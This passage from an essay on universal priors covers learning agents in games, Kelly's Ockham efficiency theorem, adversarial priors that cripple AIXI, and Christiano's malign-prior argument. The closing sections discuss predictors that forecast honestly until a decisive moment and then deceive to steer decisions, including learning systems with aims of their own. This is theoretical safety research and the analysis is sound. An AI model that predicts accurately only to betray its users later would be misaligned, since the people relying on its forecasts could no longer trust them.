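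Players who don't know the game may never reach an equilibrium, because a bad prior can make experimenting seem too risky. Both papers therefore use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by the probability it currently assigns to each, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. In any computable game, the probability that each player using this method is within ε of a best reply approaches 1.

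Reflective oracles are not computable, but Leike and colleagues show that one is computable in the limit. Their algorithm proposes rounded answers to the first k queries and checks them by running the programs involved for k steps. It then extends the list, revising earlier answers if no extension passes the check. Each answer eventually settles, but there is no general way to tell when. Wyeth and colleagues extend this to games with more than two moves.

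All the players must also use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this requirement hard to justify for real agents, though they speculate that it might suit members of the same culture. Demski and Garrabrant note that the agents have unlimited processing power and know every consequence of their beliefs, so the solution does not help with logical uncertainty.

### Agents that predict their own actions

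In 2023 Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts its own later actions instead of assuming they will be optimal. It chooses the action with the highest expected value given those predictions. Their argument assumed a class of strategies that contains the agent itself, but they did not construct one. Wyeth and colleagues show that programs with access to a reflective oracle form such a class.

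In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), each hypothesis is a "universe" that contains both the agent and its environment, and generates both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent's own choice can therefore be evidence about what similar agents will do. The Occam prior encourages this, because two similar agents take less space to describe together than two unrelated ones.

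Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. If an agent believes the other player will make the same choice as it does with probability c, it expects 3c from cooperating and c + 5(1 − c) from defecting. It therefore cooperates if c is above 5/7, or about 71%. An agent that treats the other's choice as independent of its own always defects. Causal decision theorists would still recommend defecting, since cooperating does not cause the other player to cooperate.

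In matching pennies, similarity between the players does not help the matcher choose a side. If the evader plays the same side as the matcher 60% of the time, whichever side that is, the matcher wins 60% of the rounds with either side.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that with a grain of truth, their agents approach what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each player's strategy is nearly the best by its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions relate to those of others. This requirement is weaker than requiring each strategy to be nearly the best reply to the others' actual strategies. The grain of truth again comes from reflective oracles, so the theory has the same limits on computability and need for private random answers.

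### Guaranteeing half the rounds

Infra-Bayesianism, a framework that Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, does not require the prior to contain the opponent's exact strategy. Kosoy argues on the podcast AXRP that an agent is too big to be one of its own hypotheses, since it has to work with all of them. If the environment contains something that predicts the agent, the agent cannot also predict that environment exactly. Each hypothesis in infra-Bayesianism is therefore a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. For example, a hypothesis might specify that every even-numbered bit of a sequence is zero and leave the odd-numbered bits unspecified. The agent has a prior over such sets and judges a policy by its lowest expected value under any distribution in a set.

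In matching pennies, let the matcher play heads with probability p and the evader with probability q. The matcher wins with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Suppose the matcher's hypothesis allows every q from 0 to 1. For a fixed p, the matcher's probability of winning is linear in q, so it is lowest either at q = 0, where it equals 1 − p, or at q = 1, where it equals p. The guaranteed value is the smaller of these two numbers, which is largest at p = 1/2. The matcher therefore plays 50:50 and is guaranteed to win half the rounds on average.

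The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked why one could not average over the set. If the matcher considers all values of q equally likely, their average is 1/2, so the matcher seems to win half the rounds whatever p it chooses. A Bayesian matcher would therefore be willing to play heads every time, and would then lose every round to an evader who knew this. Kosoy objects that averaging turns a hypothesis that leaves some bits open into one that makes definite predictions about them.

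A narrower set lets the agent do better. If q lies between 0.3 and 0.45, the matcher should always play tails, which guarantees at least 55%. If the matcher learns only that the evader always plays tails in even-numbered rounds, it can win all of those and half of the others, or 75% of all rounds. But if the evader follows a pattern that none of the agent's hypotheses describes, the agent may win only half the rounds where a better learner would win nearly all.

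The guarantee holds when the opponent knows p but cannot see how the agent's coin lands. An opponent who could see the coin would reduce the guaranteed value to zero for every p. Updating is also harder than for an ordinary Bayesian, because applying Bayes' rule separately to each distribution in a set can make the agent depart from its earlier plan. The agent can avoid this by choosing its whole policy at the start, or by replacing convex sets with the more general objects that Kosoy and Appel introduced.

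### What a learner can do with private coins

Brand and Dowe also consider players whose programs may run forever. A player's move is heads if its program accepts and tails if it rejects or never halts. Nobody could referee this game, but it shows what different kinds of program can achieve in principle. The matcher now has an advantage. It can go through all programs in order and copy each one until it loses a round, so it loses only finitely many rounds. If the evader's program never halts, the copy never halts either, and the moves still match. The evader cannot use the same method to avoid matching, because its program would have to halt exactly when the matcher's does not.

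Randomness becomes useful in a variant where the evader fixes all its moves in advance. The evader picks a program and plays heads in round n exactly when that program never halts on input n. No deterministic learner can match every such sequence, because for any deterministic learner, one of these sequences always plays the opposite of what the learner plays after losing every previous round.

A learner with random bits can match any of these sequences in almost every round, with probability 1. It uses some of its moves to find out how many computations halt. For example, it can run a program that accepts only if at least 512 of the next 1,023 computations halt. Ten such tests, each halving the possibilities, determine exactly how many of the 1,023 will halt. The learner then runs them all in parallel until that many have stopped, at which point the rest must run forever. Legg's powerful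 predictors have a similar count built in, while this learner obtains it during play.

The players see only which rounds they won, so to work out the answers to its questions, the learner must know what the evader played in the rounds it used to ask them. Later in the game it has already predicted those moves, but at the start it must guess two of them. A random guess at both is right a quarter of the time, and the learner can keep trying new guesses and different candidates for the evader's program. Once it can predict 1,023 moves, it can win 1,012 of those rounds and use the other 11 to ask about the next batch. The share of rounds it loses falls towards zero.

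This works only because the evader does not react to the results. Suppose instead that it can react, and that its move counts as heads when its program never halts. It can then go through the learner's possible programs in order and play the opposite of each. Choosing a program at random at the start does not help the learner, because the evader eventually reaches that program and wins every round after that. As Brand and Dowe point out, no single program can produce an arbitrary infinite sequence of coin tosses. Tossing a new coin in every round therefore gives the learner a defence that choosing a program in advance cannot. The learner then wins half the rounds in the long run, provided that the evader cannot see each toss before moving.

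## Can a preference for simpler hypotheses be exploited?

An agent with an Occam prior bets on simple patterns, and anyone can know this in advance. Putnam's diagonal construction gives, for any computable predictor, a sequence that defeats it, whether or not the predictor favors simple patterns, but building the sequence requires a copy of the predictor. An adversary exploiting an Occam prior might need much less, perhaps only the language in which the agent measures simplicity.

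A preference for simpler hypotheses does not improve an agent's predictions on average across all possible data. For example, an agent might use a deterministic rule to guess each bit of a 20-bit string from the bits before it. There are 1,048,576 such strings. However a string begins, half of its possible continuations have a 0 next and half have a 1, so every rule averages ten mistakes, whether it favours simple patterns, favours complicated ones or always guesses 0. Each pattern of correct and incorrect guesses occurs for exactly one string, so every rule also predicts one string perfectly and gets every bit of another wrong. David Wolpert proved general results of this kind in the 1990s, now known as no-free-lunch theorems.

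The average gives every string the same weight, so it amounts to the coin-toss prior, from which no agent can learn. The theorems therefore leave open whether simple patterns are a good bet in the actual world. Wolpert (1990), in *The Relationship Between Occam's Razor and Convergent Guessing*, had already suggested that this depends on which problems arise in our universe, so a proof from first principles might be impossible. He instead proved that if a learner's guesses get better on average as it sees more examples, then choosing the simplest guess also helps, given enough examples. Under his unusual definition, the simplest guess is the one that the most possible settings of the learner would produce.

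An anti-Occam prior gives more probability to hypotheses with longer descriptions. No prior can do this for an infinite list of hypotheses. If a hypothesis has probability p, at most 1/p hypotheses can be at least as probable, so nearly all of the infinitely many longer ones must be less probable. But an agent can have an anti-Occam prior over hypotheses of up to 100 bits, for example, with each extra bit doubling a hypothesis's probability. A 10-bit law such as "every bit is zero" then starts with 1/2^90 of the probability of each 100-bit hypothesis. After a run of zeros, the agent puts most of its probability on the longest hypotheses that still fit.

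A related agent reverses Laplace's rule of succession, so after 100 ones in a row it assigns a probability of 1/102, instead of 101/102, to the next bit being a one. If the ones continue, each wrong prediction makes it more confident that the next bit will be a zero. Its forecasts obey the laws of probability, and over all 20-bit strings it makes as many mistakes in total as any other agent, so an argument against it can't rest on incoherence or on that total.

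### Counting effects that may appear at any time

The philosopher Kevin Kelly has looked for an argument for Ockham's razor that does not assume the world is simple. In *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, Kelly and Mayo-Wilson reject the usual Bayesian defence as circular, because it starts from a prior that favours simple theories. They also reject the defence that scientists who prefer simple theories eventually reach the truth. A scientist could insist on a complicated theory until some fixed date, return to the simplest one if the expected complications had not appeared, and still reach the truth eventually.

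Kelly instead counts how many times a scientist has to reverse a conclusion before reaching the truth. *Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem*, a post explaining his work, illustrates this with a game about the number of fundamental particles. The number is finite, but a particle may take any length of time to appear. In each round, a player called Nature either reveals a new particle or does nothing. The scientist then names a total or declines to answer, and must eventually settle on the true total.

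Suppose that physicists have found 11 particles and want to know how many exist. A scientist who follows Ockham's razor says 11. A hasty colleague says 12, and Nature reveals no new particle. The colleague must eventually switch to 11, since otherwise he would never reach the truth if there were only 11. Nature waits until he switches and then reveals a twelfth particle. He has now changed his answer twice, from 12 to 11 and back, while the first scientist has changed only once.

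| Particles still to appear | Most reversals if the scientist always names the known total | Most reversals if the scientist starts one too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |

No scientist can guarantee fewer reversals than the middle column shows. Nature can wait until the scientist says 11, reveal another particle, wait until the scientist says 12, and so on. The scientist has to state the current count eventually, because another particle may never appear.

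The general theorem measures a theory's complexity by how many times Nature could force a method to change its answer on the way to that theory. In fitting curves to slightly inexact data, for example, a straight line is simpler than a parabola, because a very flat parabola can look like a line for arbitrarily long. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson compare methods that converge to the truth and never contradict the data. Under some conditions on the problem, the methods that change their answer the fewest times in the worst case are exactly those that follow two rules: they name a theory only if it is the single simplest one that fits the data, and they keep it for as long as that remains true. Any method that breaks either rule does worse than some rival at every level of complexity.

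If Nature can keep producing new effects, the overall worst case is infinite for everyone, so the comparison has to go level by level. Computer scientists similarly compare the running times of algorithms separately for each input length.

Counting reversals gives a scientist who has already chosen too complex a theory no reason to return to the simplest one. Returning counts as a reversal, and if the scientist waits, Nature can only force that same reversal later. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson therefore also count how late the reversals come. They argue that someone does not have knowledge if Nature could still force them to give up the belief by showing them only true evidence, so it is better to give it up sooner. By that measure, the scientist should return to the simplest theory immediately.

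### Why coin tosses do not help the scientist

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson prove that a scientist cannot do better than the deterministic rule by choosing theories partly at random, even though randomising protects a player of rock-paper-scissors. A method that converges to the truth must name the true theory with probability approaching 1. Nature can therefore wait until the scientist is 99.9% likely to say 11, and then reveal the twelfth particle. Nature does not need to see the coin tosses, because by then they hardly affect the answer. If n particles are still to appear, Nature can force an expected number of reversals as close to n as it likes, while the deterministic scientist never makes more than n.

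Tossing coins can also add reversals. Suppose a scientist tosses a fair coin each round to decide whether to name the simplest theory or decline to answer. In each round after the first, there is a 1/4 chance that the scientist named a theory in the previous round and now declines to answer. Over ten rounds, this adds an average of 2.25 reversals that Nature did not cause.

### What the theorem leaves open

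The theorem does not show that simpler theories are more likely to be true, or even that following the razor always leads to fewer reversals. If Nature reveals the twelfth particle immediately after the hasty colleague says 12, he makes no reversals and the careful scientist makes one. The theorem also gives no probabilities, so an agent that has to bet on the next particle cannot use it to set odds.

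In the comments on *Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem*, a critic raised one of Kelly's own examples, a device that has emitted a particle every ten seconds for a million seconds. If the question is how many particles it will emit in total, Kelly's razor does not predict another in ten seconds, and Kelly accepts this. The post's author replied that one could instead ask whether the device emits a particle every ten seconds always or only sometimes. "Always" is then the simpler theory, because a device that keeps to this schedule only sometimes can look like one that always does. The razor's prediction therefore depends on how the question is put. The critic also suspected that the rules of the game had been designed to make this version of the razor win.

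Kelly's simplicity also differs from description length. If physicists know of 254 particles, "254" is the simplest theory in Kelly's sense, because a world with 256 can look like a world with 254 but not the other way round. However, 256 is a power of two, so in many languages it has a shorter description than 254. If an agent's Occam prior favours 256 for that reason, Nature can make the agent change its mind once more than necessary, just as it can with the hasty colleague. Kelly's theorem therefore supports an Occam prior only where hypotheses with shorter descriptions also posit fewer unseen effects.

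### A language that stops an agent from experimenting

Changing the programming language does little harm to a predictor that uses Solomonoff's prior, since it raises the mistake bound by at most the length of an interpreter. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI, which uses such a prior to choose actions, has no similar guarantee. For any computable policy, they construct a prior that makes AIXI follow the policy as long as it expects more than a small amount ε of reward from doing so.

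Suppose an agent can press a left or a right button in each round. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The left button always gives a reward of 0.1 and the right button always gives 1, but the agent does not know this. An adversary wants it to press left forever. The adversary defines a "hell" environment that exactly matches the predictions of an ordinary universal prior while the agent presses left. If the agent ever presses right, hell gives a reward of 0 from then on.

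The new prior gives hell a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary prior a weight of ε/2. With ε = 0.01, hell is 100 times as heavy, so the agent gives it a probability of 100/101. Assume that the ordinary prior expects more than 0.01 a round from pressing left at the start. As the payments come in, that expectation approaches 0.1. For the right button, even if the ordinary prior expects the highest possible reward,

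value of right ≤ 100/101 × 0 + 1/101 × 1 ≈ 0.0099

The agent therefore presses left. While it does, hell and the ordinary prior assign the same probability to everything that happens, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds at 100 to 1 even after a million rounds. The agent never tries the right button, so it never learns that hell does not exist. It would try the right button only if it came to expect less than about 0.01 from the left one.

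This prior is still universal because it gives every computable environment some probability. In *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, an online discussion of the result, a reader pointed out that the same construction gives an agent that qualifies as an AIXI but only prints "I am stupid". Punishing it might not help if ε is tiny, because an occasional accidental reward could keep its expectations above the threshold.

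By the usual measure, the bad language in the example is close to the ordinary one, because an interpreter for the ordinary language takes only about seven bits in it. Using the bad language would raise a predictor's mistake bound by about seven, but it makes AIXI lose nine tenths of its possible reward forever. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, so wrong hypotheses lose weight, whereas AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict how well its own policy will do, but not how well other policies would have done.

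Prediction is also unsafe if an agent treats its guesses as actions and looks many rounds ahead. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for each correct bit, and the adversary chooses a policy that gets only every third bit right. Guessing at random would earn an average of 1/2 per round, but the agent follows the policy and earns an average of 1/3. An agent that maximizes only the next reward still succeeds at this task, because later punishments do not affect its choices.

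Leike and Hutter's other construction works on an agent that cares only about the first m rounds. Every program begins with m extra bits, and the machine running it reverses the agent's kth action whenever the kth bit is 1. All combinations of the extra bits have the same weight, so every sequence of actions has the same expected reward. The agent has no reason to prefer any action, so its actions depend entirely on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a prior that prevents AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI with limits on program length and running time, from taking any action.

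These results also undermine the claim that AIXI is the best possible agent. Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest score if the test uses the same prior as the agent. If the priors differ, AIXI can score close to the lowest possible, while an agent that does nothing can score close to the highest. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of language.

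### Forcing the agent to explore

Leike and Hutter call the languages in their proofs unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal, requiring short interpreters in both directions between a language and some reference language, would only move the problem to the choice of reference. It would also do little to exclude the language in the example, which is easy to define because "always press left" is a simple policy. Several readers of *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* expected an ordinary language such as C++ to be safe. It seems likely to be safe from constructions as artificial as these, but nobody in the discussion had a proof.

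Another remedy is to make the agent experiment whatever its prior recommends. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds forced exploration to a Bayesian agent. In every computable environment, whatever the language, its average performance approaches the best possible from its current situation. But as Leike and Hutter point out, the agent has to take actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by entering a trap, because the best possible performance from there may be very poor.

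Some participants in the online discussion proposed a separate learning phase, during which an operator would override the agent and make it try many actions. A critic gave the counterexample of a prior that puts a large weight on a world just like ours, except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun. No reasonable learning phase would test that belief. The critic also imagined two theories of physics that fit all the data so far, and an experiment that would distinguish them but destroy the universe if the second were true. Whether to run the experiment depends on how probable the second theory is, so a rule that forces exploration cannot replace a good prior.

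In these constructions, the adversary chooses the language before the agent starts. It doesn't have to predict the agent or respond to it, because its own caution makes the agent perform badly. An adversary that chooses the environment rather than the language needs to know only the agent's first action. It can make that action lead to a reward of 0 forever and any other action lead to a reward of 1 forever. No prior protects an agent against this, since every agent has to take a first action.

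### Short programs that contain other worlds

Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that an adversary might be able to exploit Solomonoff's prior even if nobody had tampered with the language. Two later posts give names to the parts of the argument and put rough numbers on it: Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, and Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Wyeth calls the universe of the agent that uses the prior Predictoria, and the universe of those who want to steer it Adversaria. The argument has six premises:

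1. Solomonoff's prior counts the length of a program and ignores its running time, so a short program can run a whole universe.
2. In some of these universes, intelligent beings evolve without the program having to describe them.
3. Some of these beings want to influence other universes, and they work out that agents there use Solomonoff's prior to make important decisions.
4. They can control some place in their own universe that a short program could read as its output.
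5. By simulating Predictoria, they can produce the same data there that the agent has seen, so the program that runs Adversaria keeps its weight while other programs lose theirs.
6. This program is about as short as the shortest honest program for the agent's data, or shorter.

If all six hold, the beings in Adversaria can predict correctly for years and then change their output at a decisive moment. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a use of the prior that would give them a reason to do so. In that use, a person in a sealed room thinks about a question for a year, and other people use the predictor to learn the answer in advance. Controlling the forecast would let the beings control what those other people do next.

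Xu argues for the first two premises with Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off. In the most suitable languages, a program for the rules takes about six bytes. Xu guesses that eight more bytes could specify a starting pattern from which intelligent life would develop, and that two more could specify which cell to read as output. He estimates the total at 10 to 1,000 bytes, while he thinks an agent that uses the prior for an important decision will have seen at least a million bytes of relevant information. These are guesses, and nobody has found a pattern in the Game of Life that produces intelligence.

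Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then deceives need not be longer than one that only predicts correctly. The program specifies only the laws and starting conditions of a universe, whose inhabitants plan the deception themselves, so it needs no instruction to deceive. The shortest program for a task can also work in an unexpected way. Xu imagines a version of Python in which one must type every letter of a command ten times but can type text in quotation marks normally. The shortest way to write almost any program would be to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and run it with a single command typed with repeated letters, which would lose any safety feature of the new language.

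### Where the steering program saves bits

An honest program has to specify the laws and starting conditions of Predictoria and then the location of the agent's data in that universe. Specifying the location may add a lot to the program's length, because data could come from a huge number of places. The beings in Adversaria can ignore most of those places. *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* describes them sampling civilisations, picking out the data to which those civilisations apply Solomonoff's prior, and giving more attention to cases where their own universe has a high prior weight and steering the forecast matters more to them.

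Xu estimates that only one universe in a million to a billion would use a language that suits Adversaria well enough. Concentrating on those universes makes Adversaria's output a million to a billion times more probable there, a gain of 20 to 30 bits. If one decision in a thousand is important, concentrating on important decisions adds another 10 bits.

Suppose the honest program uses 500 bits to specify its universe and 200 to find the data, for a total of 700. Suppose the steering program also uses 500 bits to specify Adversaria, plus 20 to read its output and the equivalent of 150 for its inhabitants' choice among possible targets, for a total of 670. The prior then gives the steering program about a billion times more weight. If Adversaria took 60 more bits, the honest program would instead get about a billion times more weight. Nobody can calculate the real lengths to anything like this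 accuracy.

Wei Dai supported the argument with a different comparison, which Wyeth quotes. If Adversaria has the same laws of physics as Predictoria and runs a trillion simulations of it, each simulation seems to need about as long a description as the real planet, so together the simulations would outweigh it. In the comments, Wyeth denied that a trillion simulations give Adversaria a trillion times the weight of one. Picking out one simulation among a trillion takes about 40 bits, which divides its weight by about a trillion.

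The mistake bound does not rule out this kind of steering. If the honest program is 700 bits long, a predictor with Solomonoff's prior may make up to 700 mistakes, and one mistake at the right moment could be enough to steer it.

### Whether the prior is simply right

One reply is that the argument does not describe an attack. If Solomonoff's prior is the right way to weigh hypotheses, and it gives a high probability to being in a simulation whose owners may interfere, then a reasonable person should take that possibility equally seriously. Wyeth used to hold this view but changed his mind, partly through discussions with several researchers, particularly Sam Eisenstat.

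He was persuaded because people know that anything that makes predictions about our universe, such as a brain or a computer, is also part of it, and Solomonoff's prior leaves this out. Under the prior, the data could come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so an honest program needs extra bits to specify that they come from a sensor attached to a decision-maker. The program that runs Adversaria can leave out most of these bits because its inhabitants are interested only in decision-makers. The steering program's advantage therefore comes from a mistake in the prior, and people who do not make that mistake have no reason to accept the conclusion that follows from it.

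Wyeth changed his mind only partly. He is not sure that the saving in description length is enough to offset the length added by Adversaria's laws of physics, though he thinks the two may be close. He compares the argument to a claim that a thinking being should believe in a creator who resembles it and will punish it for disobedience, because without such a creator it would more likely have been a rock. He had assumed that such reasoning would fail under Solomonoff's prior, but he now thinks the prior gives it more weight than people should. He still guesses that the prior is not malign in practice.

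Another critic in the comments thought the problem lay in how the agent makes decisions. An agent could refuse to do what simulators want, and if they foresaw this, they would have no reason to simulate it. The reply was that an agent needs beliefs about its situation before it can decide anything. An agent whose prior the simulators have captured expects some actions to turn out badly, but doesn't see this as a threat it could refuse.

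### Which premises remain in dispute

The first premise follows from the definition of Solomonoff's prior, and the dispute is about the rest. Wyeth questions whether a universe can be simple and also produce intelligent life early enough. If life appears very late, the program may need many bits to specify when to start reading the output. Xu answers that some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, so a late start can be specified in few bits, provided it matches one of those numbers.

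The motives of the beings in Adversaria are also uncertain. Wyeth suspects that caring about influence over other mathematically possible universes is a philosophical mistake, which advanced civilisations might not make. Simulating other universes would also take computing power they could use for something else. If many civilisations tried to steer the same decision in different directions, they might cancel each other out. Xu replies that the simplest of them might have most of the influence, or that a hundred equally simple ones could each try with a 1% chance. Each would then get about a hundredth of the gains without interfering with the others.

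Adversaria may also lose weight over time, because each important moment that passes without interference is evidence that the agent is not in a simulation of this kind. Wei Dai suggested that the simulators could stop each simulation after interfering and start a new one from the real history, so that their total weight would not fall. Wyeth answers that a program also has to specify the moment of interference, and only a limited number of moments have short descriptions. An agent should therefore eventually learn that nobody is going to interfere, but this could take many years.

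In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) objects that Solomonoff's prior is uncomputable. Beings inside a computable universe cannot calculate it, so they cannot exactly simulate anyone who uses it. Wyeth likewise lists the difficulty Adversaria and Predictoria would have reasoning about each other. Anyone using the prior in our universe would have to approximate it, and he leaves open whether the argument applies to approximations.

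An approximation that limits the running time of programs would exclude most simulated universes. One of Wyeth's readers favoured this defence and pointed out that the mistake bound still holds for programs within the limits. Another replied that the limit would usually also exclude our own universe, because simulating it takes so much computation. The predictor would then have to rely on fast programs that happened to forecast well. Some of those might be learning systems with aims of their own, which could forecast accurately until a false forecast served those aims.
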